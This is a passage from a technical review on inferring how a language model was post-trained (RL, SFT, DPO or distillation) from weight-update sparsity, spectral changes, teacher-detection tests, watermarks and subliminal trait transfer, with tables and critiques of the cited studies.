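| GiGPO ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GiGPO | Simulated household tasks |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B-DPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | Instruction following |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B-SimPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SimPO | Instruction following |

All eight had nearly unchanged singular values, small rotations of the top directions, and changes mostly outside the principal weights, as had the models trained by RL on mathematics. The evidence is weaker than it may seem from the list, because Zhu and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a few example layers and the six agents come from only two starting checkpoints. The comparison also lacks the most important control, a model trained by SFT on recorded tool use at a similarly low learning rate.

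Even so, there is little reason to expect a larger survey to find a difference in these measures, because they depend on the size of the update, the number format and the starting matrix. None of these has to change when a model is rewarded for completing a web search instead of getting a sum right. Wu, Li and colleagues' earlier remark that RL-trained agents had relatively low update sparsity suggests that agentic runs may change more weights, but a longer run on mathematics would do that too.

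Rank-one dominance doesn't identify agents either. Cai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play a simple form of poker against itself, where its moves affect what happens next. The fully trained model won 65% of its games against a Gemini model, and the rank-one version won 62%.

Bayes' rule shows how little an inspector learns from such a pattern:

$$\frac{P(\text{agentic}\mid\text{pattern})}{P(\text{other RL}\mid\text{pattern})}=\frac{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{agentic})}{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{other RL})}\times\frac{P(\text{agentic})}{P(\text{other RL})}.$$

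If the pattern is about equally common after agentic RL and other RL, the first factor on the right is close to 1, and an inspector who thought the two equally likely before looking at the weights should still think so afterwards. The same holds for RL and DPO. The pattern is evidence against a large, fast SFT stage, which would have distorted the spectrum.

Any trace of the task is more likely to be in the signed update. An inspector could train a reference agent from the same starting checkpoint and compute the cosine between its update and the suspect model's. Since RL updates for different tasks have a cosine near zero, a clearly positive value would be evidence that the suspect model was trained on a similar task. But the method works only if two runs on similar agentic tasks move the weights in a similar direction, and even then SFT on recordings of an agent might move them the same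 way.

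## Controlled experiments on learning rate and on-policy data

In the released models, small learning rates and on-policy text usually occur together, so surveys of checkpoints can't show which of the two leaves so many weights unchanged. An experiment can vary one while holding the other fixed. Three Cambridge researchers did this in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* using distillation, in which either the student or the teacher can write the training text while the rest of the procedure stays the same.

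### Distillation with the causes separated

For each prompt, one of the two models writes a response of $L$ tokens, and the student minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{D_1+D_2+\cdots+D_L}{L}\right],$$

where $D_n$ measures how much student and teacher disagree about token $n$, given the tokens before it. Training is on-policy if the student writes the responses and off-policy if the teacher does. For $D_n$, the researchers used two versions of the KL divergence. Forward KL mainly penalizes a student that gives little probability to tokens the teacher favours. Reverse KL mainly penalizes one that favours tokens the teacher considers unlikely. Developers often pair on-policy text with reverse KL and off-policy text with forward KL, so the researchers tested all four combinations, each at learning rates of $10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$.

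The students were Llama models with 1 billion parameters. Their 8-billion-parameter teachers had each first learned one of three tasks: medical questions, science questions or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. The researchers trained all of each student's weights for 150 steps, with three random seeds per setting, and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by less than $10^{-6}$.

Training left 85.3% to 89.6% of weights unchanged at the lower learning rate, but only 51.9% to 60.0% at the higher rate. Whether the data was on-policy or off-policy made much less difference, and off-policy training left at least as many weights unchanged in every matched comparison. This contradicts Mukherjee and colleagues' explanation for sparse updates, at least for distillation.

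The result isn't due to student and teacher writing similar text. At the start of on-policy training, the student gave its own tokens an average probability of about 80%, while the teacher gave them about 20%. The researchers also tried writers in between the two models, using

$$\pi_\lambda(v)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(v)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(v)^{(1-\lambda)/2}$$

for the probability of token $v$. This gives the teacher at $\lambda=-1$ and the student at $\lambda=1$. With a modified formula, they went beyond both ends, to text that one model liked much better than the other did. The share of unchanged weights barely depended on $\lambda$. The effect of the learning rate also persisted without gradient clipping, with KL estimated from single tokens, and in Qwen models. In a longer mathematics experiment of up to 1,000 steps, with one run per setting, 92% to 93% of weights were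 unchanged at the lower rate and 63% to 70% at the higher one.

In a finer sweep of learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $6\times10^{-5}$, the share of unchanged weights fell roughly linearly. This is close to what rounding should produce. A bf16 weight changes only if the update exceeds a certain fraction of the weight's size, so the size of the largest weight an update can change is proportional to the size of the update. Weights near zero are spread fairly evenly, so while this cut-off is small, the share of weights below it also grows roughly in proportion to the update.

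Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that a single step can change a bf16 weight only if its magnitude is below about 256 times the learning rate, which is 0.0026 at $10^{-5}$ and 0.013 at $5\times10^{-5}$. If the weights followed a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, 10% and 48% of them would be below these values in magnitude. In the 150-step Llama runs, 10–15% and 40–48% of the weights changed. This match is suspiciously close, because 150 steps should change many more weights than one step. It would make sense if training kept the weights only in bf16, so that small steps never accumulated. In that case, the effect of the learning rate would be real, but the exact percentages wouldn't apply to software that keeps 32-bit copies.

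Under the earlier predictions, the result favours rounding over on-policy text as the cause of sparsity, because off-policy training at the lower learning rate changed far fewer weights than on-policy training at the higher rate. But no student in these comparisons received a reward, and even the lower rate was at least ten times the rates in most of the RL runs that Mukherjee and colleagues surveyed.

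The distillation experiment also can't rule out that a noisier training signal leaves more weights unchanged, even at the same learning rate. In both conditions, the teacher graded the student at every token, so the gradients probably contained similar amounts of information. RL may supply only one bit per response, which makes its gradients noisier. Noisy steps partly cancel, so 400 random steps move a weight only about a twentieth as far as 400 steps in one direction.

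Learning rate also affected forgetting more than the choice of which model wrote the training text. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. An inspector therefore can't treat intact older skills as a sign of on-policy training. The result is weaker evidence against RL's Razor, which claims that when a task has many possible solutions, on-policy training finds one close to the original model. It is weaker because the target in distillation is the teacher's distribution, whichever model writes the text.

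### The learning rates behind the first survey

An appendix to *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* lists the learning rates used to train the checkpoints in Mukherjee and colleagues' survey. The table shows these rates alongside the survey's figures for the percentage of weights that training left unchanged. It omits R1-Zero because the appendix gives no learning rate for it. For the three SFT models, the survey gives a range of percentages.

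| Trained model | Method | Learning rate | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2 SFT | SFT | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 6–15% |
| Mistral ORPO (beta) | ORPO | $8\times10^{-6}$ | 76.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | SFT | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 6–15% |
| Tülu 3 70B SFT | SFT | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 6–15% |
| DeepSeekMath | GRPO | $10^{-6}$ | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-Instruct SimPO | SimPO | $10^{-6}$ | 76.4% |
| Math-Shepherd | PPO | $10^{-6}$ | 80.8% |
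| Eurus-2 PRIME | PRIME | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 77.0% |
| Llama-3 KTO | KTO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 81.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 81.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B DPO | DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 95.2% |
| Eurus KTO | KTO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 96.0% |

In the table, the median learning rate is $5\times10^{-6}$ for SFT and $5\times10^{-7}$ for the other methods. Apart from the ORPO model, every listed model trained at $10^{-6}$ or less kept at least two thirds of its weights unchanged, and every one trained at a higher rate kept at most 15%.

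Two cases fit the learning-rate explanation badly. Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter SFT model was trained at only twice the learning rate of DeepSeekMath and Math-Shepherd, yet at most 15% of its weights were unchanged. The ORPO model was trained at four times that SFT model's rate, yet 76.9% of its weights were unchanged. The ORPO result also fits the on-policy explanation badly, because the ORPO loss includes ordinary SFT on responses from a fixed dataset, and training started directly from a base model.

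The number of steps could explain the part of the difference between the Tülu model's SFT and DPO stages that the learning rate doesn't. By the noise calculation used earlier, typical weights must have moved about ten times as far in SFT, which left 15% of weights unchanged, as in DPO, which left 95.2% unchanged. The learning rate accounts for a factor of four. The remaining factor of 2.6 would take about seven times as many steps, since distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. Such a ratio isn't unusual, as SFT in Olmo 3 ran for nearly forty times as many steps as DPO.

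The number format may also explain why only some of the ORPO model's weights changed. If training stored the weights in bf16, a single step at the model's learning rate could change only weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude, and smaller updates to the other weights would be lost to rounding. In Math-Shepherd, another Mistral model, at least 28% of the weights are that small. This is close to the 26.8% of the ORPO model's weights that changed under the strictest tolerance. The agreement could be a coincidence, but the developers' training code would show whether the weights were stored in bf16.

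Batch size matters because it determines how many steps a dataset provides. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO on Tülu's preference data in batches of 32, 63.3% of weights stayed unchanged, compared with 81.4% in the released 8-billion-parameter model. If the released model used batches of 128, as the researchers did in another experiment on the same data, their run took four times as many steps. For that increase, the noise calculation predicts an even larger fall, to about 49%. The learning rates may also have differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size.

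### Why RL developers stay at low rates

A high learning rate could make an RL update dense, but the GRPO runs of Miahi and Belilovsky broke down above about $5\times10^{-6}$. SFT has no comparable limit near this value, so developers can use low or high rates for it. A dense update after a short run is therefore evidence of some training other than RL, while a sparse update is compatible with either RL or SFT.

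The limit isn't universal, since the Cambridge researchers trained two of their three Llama teachers with GRPO at $10^{-5}$ for 500 steps and got usable models. They used LoRA, which applies the learning rate to the entries of two thin matrices and not directly to the model's weights, so their rate isn't comparable to one used in full fine-tuning. A developer who merged a LoRA update into the weights could publish an RL-trained model with more changed weights than Miahi and Belilovsky's results suggest.

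Miahi and Belilovsky cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that RL in full 32-bit precision also eliminates the sparsity. This agrees with the measurements by Hu and colleagues described earlier, in which almost all 32-bit master weights changed between synchronizations. So RL doesn't always leave most weights unchanged, and the share that stays identical depends on how the developer trained and stored the weights.

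### SFT and RL at the same learning rate

If SFT and RL updates differed only because of learning rate, the two methods would produce similar updates at the same rate. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model by each method for one pass through the data, with the same learning rate and amount of data. They then reset a random share of each update to zero and measured the average score on six reasoning benchmarks.

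| Share of the update removed | RL score | SFT score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 29.3 |
| 10% | – | 29.6 |
| 50% | 29.9 | 28.4 |

Removing half of the update lowered the RL model's score by 5.6 points and the SFT model's by 0.9. In a second test, discarding a random half of the gradient's entries at every training step lowered the final score by 4.23 points for RL and 0.7 for SFT. The paper concludes that SFT updates are redundant and RL updates "parsimonious".

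The size of the updates could produce the same result. If $m$ is a random mask that removes a share $p$ of the entries, the pruned update is

$$m\odot\Delta\theta=(1-p)\,\Delta\theta+\varepsilon,\qquad \|\varepsilon\|_2\approx\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\|\Delta\theta\|_2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. At $p=0.5$, pruning is the same as halving the update and adding noise of equal length. A model that had moved further than it needed to would lose little from halving. The small gain from removing 10% of the SFT update, which Yuan and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting, fits this explanation. The RL run may simply have stopped while it was still improving.

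In a separate comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that SFT moved the weights much further than RL in every layer. They used the settings from their main experiments, so the learning rates may not have been equal. If they were equal, the result would be good evidence that the training signal matters, because the gap would have to come from the number of steps or from how consistently the steps pointed in one direction. To separate size from redundancy, an inspector with both checkpoints and a suitable benchmark could scale both updates down smoothly, without pruning, and plot the scores against the remaining distance. This requires no training.

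SFT on a model's own accepted answers is the other natural comparison, since it keeps the on-policy text but uses the SFT loss. The two such models in Mukherjee and colleagues' survey had sparse updates, but the survey doesn't give their learning rates, so the sparsity may have come from the learning rate rather than the on-policy text. The evidence that DPO can produce dense updates is also thin. Besides Zephyr, the survey's table lists a second DPO model with a dense update, but its figure of 6.8% is the same as that of the SFT model in the row above. The survey's text gives 6.8% for Zephyr, while the table gives 7.7%. At least one of these numbers is probably a copying error.

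### Different matrices for different methods

Even if two methods change the same number of weights, they may rotate different matrices. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared released models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their alignment score measures how far post-training rotated the 256 strongest output directions of each matrix. It is based on the worst-aligned directions and layers, and a score of 1 means no rotation.

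The methods were PPO, DPO and reward-ranked fine-tuning, a form of rejection sampling that runs SFT on the model's best responses. PPO lowered the alignment mainly in the query matrices of the attention layers. Reward-ranked fine-tuning had its largest effect in the feed-forward matrices, and DPO had little effect anywhere. According to Chen and colleagues, the runs used the same data and starting model and had "aligned optimization processes". If the pattern proved reliable, it would help an inspector distinguish reward-ranked fine-tuning from RL, which is otherwise very hard because both train the model on its own rewarded text.

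But there was only one model for each method, and the differences in the overall score are small. PPO scored 0.975 and reward-ranked fine-tuning 0.961, a gap of 0.014. Two DPO models from the same project were further apart, at 0.992 and 0.957, though the lower-scoring one may have gone through SFT first. When Chen and colleagues added slight random noise to the weights of various models, some scores moved by as much as 0.017, which is also more than 0.014. Scores for the key and value matrices stayed near 1 under all three methods, but they did so even in a heavily distilled model whose query matrices scored 0.112, so their stability can't show whether a model was trained by RL.

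In Chen and colleagues' SFT runs, the score depended strongly on the length of training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on increasing amounts of instruction data, keeping the learning rate at $10^{-5}$, the batch size at 128 and the number of passes over the data at three.

| Training examples | Approximate steps | Alignment with the base |
|---|---|---|
| 5,200 | 122 | 0.976 |
| 13,000 | 305 | 0.935 |
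| 26,000 | 609 | 0.903 |
| 52,000 | 1,219 | 0.889 |

The shortest SFT run had almost the same overall score as the PPO model, though the two started from different base models. An inspector who knew only the score couldn't tell a short SFT run from RL. Looking at which matrices rotated might still distinguish them, but testing this would require several runs of each method at matched learning rates.

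The UniReason models, which earlier provided the closest thing to a controlled comparison, may be of little help here. Chen and colleagues report nearly identical scores for two SFT versions (0.358 and 0.360) and the RL version (0.356), but they compared all three with Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba had already post-trained. Zhu and colleagues give Qwen3-14B-Base as the starting checkpoint. If that is right, the scores mostly measure Alibaba's post-training.

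### What remains informative, and the missing experiment

Once the learning rate is fixed, the share of unchanged weights doesn't reveal whether the student or the teacher wrote the text in distillation. Whether it can reveal a reward is unknown. More promising measures either don't depend on the size of the update or correct for it. The cosine between two updates is one, and it separated RL from SFT in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, though at very different update sizes. Another is the shift in a matrix's singular values divided by the largest shift that an update of that size could cause. With checkpoints from within a run, an inspector could also measure how consistently the weights moved:

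$$\kappa=\frac{\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|_2}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\|_2}.$$

$\kappa$ is 1 for movement in a straight line and about $1/\sqrt T$ for a random walk of $T$ steps. Multiplying every step by the same number leaves $\kappa$ unchanged, so a constant learning rate cancels out of the formula. The rate can still affect $\kappa$ indirectly by changing the path that training takes. Rounding also distorts $\kappa$, so the checkpoints should be saved in 32-bit precision.

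None of the experiments described here compares SFT and RL at the same learning rate, for the same number of steps and over the same distance. Such an experiment would train copies of one base model by GRPO, by SFT on outside text, by SFT on the model's own freshly sampled correct answers, and by GRPO with random rewards to isolate the effect of noise. All four runs would use the same optimizer, batch size and number format, and a learning rate of about $3\times10^{-6}$, at which Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs were stable.

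A single pair of final checkpoints can't match learning rate, number of steps and distance moved, because at equal rates and steps the method with more consistent gradients will move the weights further. Saving checkpoints frequently solves this by allowing separate comparisons at equal steps and at equal distance. If SFT moves the weights as far in 60 steps as RL does in 400, one would compare both runs at step 400 for the number of changed weights and the value of $\kappa$. To see which matrices each method rotated and in which direction, one would compare SFT at step 60 with RL at step 400. Repeating the experiment with several seeds and at least one more base model would show whether any remaining difference between the methods is larger than the difference between two runs of the same method.

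## Telling reinforcement learning from distillation

A developer can train one model with RL and then use it to teach the resulting skills to another. An inspector therefore has to distinguish three training histories that can lead to similar skills: off-policy distillation (as in DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models), on-policy distillation, and distillation followed by RL (as in NVIDIA's ProRL).

On-policy distillation is now common. *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, GLM-5, the MiMo series and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with it. Some developers also mix it with RL. MiMo-V2-Flash's developers combined the teacher's score for each token with an ordinary RL advantage for getting the answer right, so a single training stage was both distillation and RL.

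Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, blur the line further by transferring only what RL changed in the teacher. They take a small model from before RL ($T_0$) and after it ($T_1$), and score each token $v$ that the student considers after the text $s$ by

$$r(v\mid s)=\log\pi_{T_1}(v\mid s)-\log\pi_{T_0}(v\mid s).$$

The score is positive for tokens that RL made more likely. If the small model's RL had fully optimized a reward with a KL penalty, the log-ratio for a whole response would equal the reward, up to a scale factor and a constant that depends on the prompt. The student therefore learns from the small model's reward without anyone checking the student's answers.

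Four hours of this training on eight GPUs raised Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3% to 58.3% on AIME 2024. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model rose from 56.7% to 63.1%, although the small teacher scored only 51.3%. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the same teacher lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score to about 50%. A developer could truthfully say that such a student was never rewarded for a correct answer, even though rewards for correct answers had shaped the signal it learned from.

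### The geometry of on-policy distillation

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, measured how each kind of training changes the weights. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base by SFT, then trained separate copies of that checkpoint by on-policy distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher and by GRPO, using the same mathematics problems for both. The spectral shift in the table is the relative change in the singular values, and the last column gives the share of changed weights that were among the smallest in their matrix.

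| Method | Starting checkpoint | Learning rate | Steps | Weights unchanged | Spectral shift | Changed weights that were small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Qwen3-8B-Base | $10^{-5}$, falling to $10^{-6}$ | 5,375 | 8.1% | about $10^{-3}$ | 31.9% |
| On-policy distillation | The SFT checkpoint | $10^{-6}$ | 299 | 51.6% | about $10^{-4}$ | 53.6% |
| RL (GRPO) | The SFT checkpoint | $10^{-6}$ | 1,023 | 77.2% | about $10^{-5}$ | 73.5% |

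The rotation of the top singular directions followed the same order. In an example layer, the angles rose above 10 degrees after SFT, were around 1 degree after on-policy distillation and stayed below 0.5 degrees after RL. Shen and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation lies between SFT and RL, somewhat closer to RL.

The SFT result is weak evidence about the training method, because SFT ran at a peak learning rate ten times higher, from a different starting checkpoint, and for at least five times as many steps. Those differences alone could have made its update dense.

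The comparison between on-policy distillation and RL is much better, because both had the same starting checkpoint, learning rate and problems. On-policy distillation changed about twice as many weights in less than a third of the steps, which learning rate can't explain. A likely reason is that RL's single reward per response gives noisier gradients, a possibility the Cambridge distillation experiments left open.

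Batch size also differed, at 64 for distillation and 512 for RL, but smaller batches usually make gradients noisier, which should have left more weights unchanged after distillation. Teacher size hardly mattered. In a 4-billion-parameter student, 50.3%, 51.1% and 51.7% of weights stayed unchanged after distillation from teachers of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The figures for small weights are easy to misread. They seem to show that RL favours small weights more strongly than distillation does. The main text counts the smallest 30% of weights as small, so 30% is also the result expected by chance. (An appendix gives 50%, but this can't apply to the SFT figure. SFT changed 92.7% of the weights in this analysis, so if half of all weights counted as small, at least 46% of the changed ones would have been small.)

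Combining these figures with the total share of changed weights gives a clearer picture.

| Method | Small weights changed | Other weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 99% | about 90% |
| On-policy distillation | about 83% | about 31% |
| RL | about 68% | about 11% |

RL changed fewer small weights than distillation did, and far fewer of the others. Rounding predicts this pattern for any smaller update.

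### Why a simple cut-off fails

Shen and colleagues tested seven models trained by on-policy distillation, varying the student, the teacher and the subject matter. Training left between 48.6% and 57.1% of each model's weights unchanged. Using the same rule for what counts as unchanged, Zhu and colleagues found that 36.3% to 91.7% of the weights were unchanged in their twelve RL models. A cut-off low enough to recognize all twelve RL models would also flag all seven distilled ones. Raising it to 58% would exclude the distilled models but miss five of the twelve RL models, including both ProRL models.

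The share of weights left unchanged varies even more in off-policy distillation. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model kept only 2.8% of its weights unchanged. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, distillation at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ left 85% to 90% unchanged, more than in eleven of the twelve RL models. That study used an absolute tolerance, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in tolerance is unlikely to explain such a high share. A developer can produce almost any figure by choosing the learning rate for distillation.

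### What checkpoints from within a run add

For a model that went through distillation and then RL, the most useful checkpoint is the one between the two stages. In the first ProRL model, RL left 38.4% of the distilled model's weights unchanged, while the earlier distillation had left 2.8% of the original Qwen weights unchanged. If the two sets of changes were independent, only about 1% of the weights would be the same in the original and final models. An inspector with only those two models would see a dense update and might conclude that the final model had undergone SFT alone.

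Checkpoints saved during a training stage could help distinguish RL from on-policy distillation. Shen and colleagues tracked the stable rank of the accumulated update, a measure of how many directions carry most of that update. The stable rank rose during SFT, fell during RL and stayed within a narrow band during on-policy distillation. RL and distillation ended at similar values, so the final checkpoints alone wouldn't have distinguished them.

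They also measured how early each run found its final directions. If $V_K(t)$ contains the top $K$ input directions of the update at step $t$, the similarity to the end of the run is

$$\mathrm{Sim}_K(t)=\frac1K\left\|V_K(t)^{\top}V_K(t_{\mathrm{end}})\right\|_F^2.$$

The overlap between two sets of directions is 1 if they span the same space, and it averages about 0.004 for 16 random directions among 4,096. On-policy distillation was already close to its final directions at the first checkpoint measured, while SFT and RL approached theirs gradually. Shen and colleagues call this early settling "subspace locking".

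The contrast with SFT is weaker than it sounds because the checkpoints were spaced differently. The developers saved a distillation checkpoint every 64 steps, so the first came about a fifth of the way through the run. They saved SFT checkpoints every 256 steps, or about every twentieth of the run. It would be fairer to compare the runs after their weights had moved the same distance.

Shen and colleagues tested whether the early directions were enough for learning by taking the top 16 directions about 20% of the way through training and restricting all later gradients to them. On-policy distillation did about as well as it had without the restriction, but SFT did worse. They didn't report the same test for RL, so the test can't yet help an inspector tell RL from distillation.

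Three further experiments tested possible causes of the steady stable rank. Keeping the teacher's scores for only a quarter or half of the tokens made little difference. Letting the teacher write the text made the update slightly larger but left its stable rank nearly the same. An inspector therefore couldn't tell from stable rank whether the student or the teacher had written the training text.

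Mixing in a reward did change the path, but only when the reward carried most of the weight. The combined advantage was

$$A^{(\alpha)}=\alpha A_{\mathrm{distillation}}+(1-\alpha)A_{\mathrm{RL}},$$

and mixtures dominated by distillation behaved like pure distillation. Stable rank could therefore miss the RL part of a mixed recipe. The evidence also comes only from Qwen3 models, and these three experiments measured only the attention matrices.

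A final model's performance is a poor substitute for its earlier checkpoints. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* distilled students on one arithmetic puzzle and then trained them for 300 RL steps on a harder version. Students distilled on their own text did better on the harder puzzle at first. After RL, though, the best scores came from students distilled on the teacher's text, and some of those students had started near 0%. An inspector who tested only the final models would be misled about how they had learned the original puzzle.

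### Naming the teacher

Instead of asking how the weights changed, an inspector can look for signs of a particular teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect model with an earlier checkpoint from the same family. They send a set of prompts to each candidate teacher and measure how well both models predict its responses. Write $\ell_M(x,y)$ for the average loss per token that model $M$ has on response $y$ to prompt $x$. The score for teacher $T$ is

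$$f_T(x)=\ell_{\mathrm{reference}}(x,y_T)-\ell_{\mathrm{suspect}}(x,y_T).$$

Suppose R1's responses have a loss of 0.90 under the reference model and 0.60 under the suspect model, while Llama's have losses of 0.80 and 0.75. Subtracting the suspect's loss from the reference's gives R1 a score of 0.30 and Llama a score of 0.05, so R1 is the more likely teacher. The subtraction matters because some teachers produce text that is easy for any model to predict.

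The method accurately identifies a teacher from a list that contains the right one. Rawat and colleagues distilled four small base models from three teachers on two sets of prompts and kept the 19 students that had improved. They identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19 students. In one case, 32 training examples were enough. The method also identified R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly released models known to have learned from it.

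When the method had only R1's final answers and not its reasoning, its accuracy on the released models fell to zero. This is a serious limitation for closed teachers that hide their reasoning. Unusual instructions to the teacher also lowered accuracy, to 50% in one experiment, but showing the teachers a few of the student's own responses raised it to 75%.

In an earlier study of text alone, *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that shared word sequences don't reliably identify a teacher, but that students copy their teachers' preferred patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. An inspector who has the weights can also use the method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). It uses the student's weights to construct test inputs, sends these to the candidate teachers and chooses the teacher whose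 outputs best match the student's. The method beat the strongest earlier ones by 59.6% and 71.2% on two image-classification datasets, but the paper tests it only on image models.

An inspector more often needs to know whether a model had any teacher, which is harder to determine. Rawat and colleagues turned their score into a yes-or-no test by checking whether the best candidate led the runner-up by more than a set margin. The test was correct in 82.9% of cases for students it hadn't seen and 60.5% when the teacher was also new. Guessing would have been correct in 50%, because half of the cases were positive. A stricter version also required statistical significance. When the teacher was new and the researchers had removed it from the list of candidates, this version still named a wrong teacher for 5 of the 19 students.

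For an inspector interested in RL, the bigger problem is that the negative cases were the same distilled students, tested against candidate teachers that didn't include the true one. None of them was trained without a teacher, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the test would mistake an RL-trained model for a distilled one.

That gap makes one of the paper's case studies hard to interpret. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Alibaba released QwQ-32B in March 2025. With the preview as the reference, R1 was the best match for QwQ-32B. Rawat and colleagues suggest that Alibaba may have trained on R1's outputs, but say the evidence isn't conclusive. QwQ-32B was also trained by RL, and two models that learn long reasoning from similar rewards might write alike. R1 was also one of the few candidates with openly available reasoning.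 Running the test on RL models with no teacher, such as Olmo 3's zero-RL models, would show how often RL alone produces such a match.

*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) has a similar problem in its formal definition, which counts a model as distilled from a teacher if some distillation loss and some dataset exist for which that model is the best fit. Read literally, this includes a model that had no contact with the teacher but happens to match it on one well-chosen prompt. An inspector needs a definition that refers to what the developer did, since two different training histories can produce the same outputs.

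On-policy distillation narrows the possible teachers. According to Pan and colleagues, most versions need the teacher's token probabilities and a vocabulary shared with the student, which rules out most closed models and most other model families. But they also describe self-distillation, in which the teacher is the student itself with a correct solution added to its prompt, so there is no outside teacher to find.

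On-policy distillation may also leave weaker traces of the teacher's style. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, the researchers told a teacher to reason in Spanish. Most students switched to Spanish almost completely, but those trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly kept to English. A test based on style could therefore miss the kind of distillation that most resembles RL.

### Watermarks that survive later training

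A teacher's owner can make detection easier by watermarking its text, using a secret key to influence which tokens it samples. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, trained one copy of a model on watermarked text and another on ordinary text from the same teacher. They then removed from the watermarked copy's update everything that lay along the ordinary one:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{wm}}=\Delta_{\mathrm{total}}-\frac{\langle\Delta_{\mathrm{total}},\Delta_{\mathrm{task}}\rangle}{\|\Delta_{\mathrm{task}}\|_2^2}\,\Delta_{\mathrm{task}}.$$

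A small step along the remaining direction erased the watermark signal, while much larger steps along the ordinary update left it detectable. This suggests that later training usually moves the weights in directions that don't disturb the signal.

Their main test needs only the suspect's text. A fixed small model converts the text into an average gradient, and the same procedure converts text that the teacher wrote with the real key and with many decoy keys. After removing directions common to ordinary models, the tester ranks the keys by how closely their gradients match the suspect's. With $M$ decoys,

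$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{decoys that match at least as well as the real key}\}}{M+1}.$$

If the suspect model never learned from watermarked text, the real key is no more likely to rank first than any decoy. With 999 decoys, it would rank first in one test out of a thousand on average. The method therefore has a known false alarm rate, which most evidence from weights lacks.

Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 students distilled from one teacher. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% with the easiest watermark setting and 45% with the hardest. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Detection still worked after further RL, so a positive result could reveal that a model had been distilled, but not whether RL had followed. Continued training on ordinary text could hide the signal from the text-based test, although it remained in the weights.

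The method works only if the owner watermarked the teacher's text and cooperates with the test. It would probably also miss on-policy distillation, because the watermarks that Chang and colleagues studied leave the teacher's average token probabilities unchanged, and the student receives only those probabilities.

### Hidden traits

Distillation can also unintentionally pass a trait from teacher to student through data that seems unrelated to it, which is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. They told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes came to favour cats too. Such experiments typically use a teacher and student with the same base model.

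An inspector may be able to find a teacher's traits directly in the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called "weight lens" that works from a single trained model. In experiments with models that handle text and images, it identified the hidden trait of nearly every student, but the researchers had planted those traits themselves. To identify a real teacher this way, an inspector would need to know of a trait that distinguishes that teacher from other models.

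*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that a teacher's preference for one colour can raise a student's preference for a different colour, sometimes more than it raises the student's preference for the teacher's own. An inspector who inferred the teacher from the student's favourite colour could therefore name the wrong teacher.

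*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that transferred traits often appear and then fade during training, so a test of the final model can miss them. Fine-tuning on data from a teacher with no planted preference also changed the students' preferences, which could cause false alarms. A KL penalty that is strongest early in training greatly reduced the transfer, so developers could suppress this evidence, even unintentionally.

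It is still unclear whether the effect occurs in ordinary training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA. If that is right, hidden traits would be of little use for studying students whose developers trained every weight.

### What the accusations of 2026 rested on

The best-known claims about distillation didn't rely on weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for Fortune, described the accusation as part of a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

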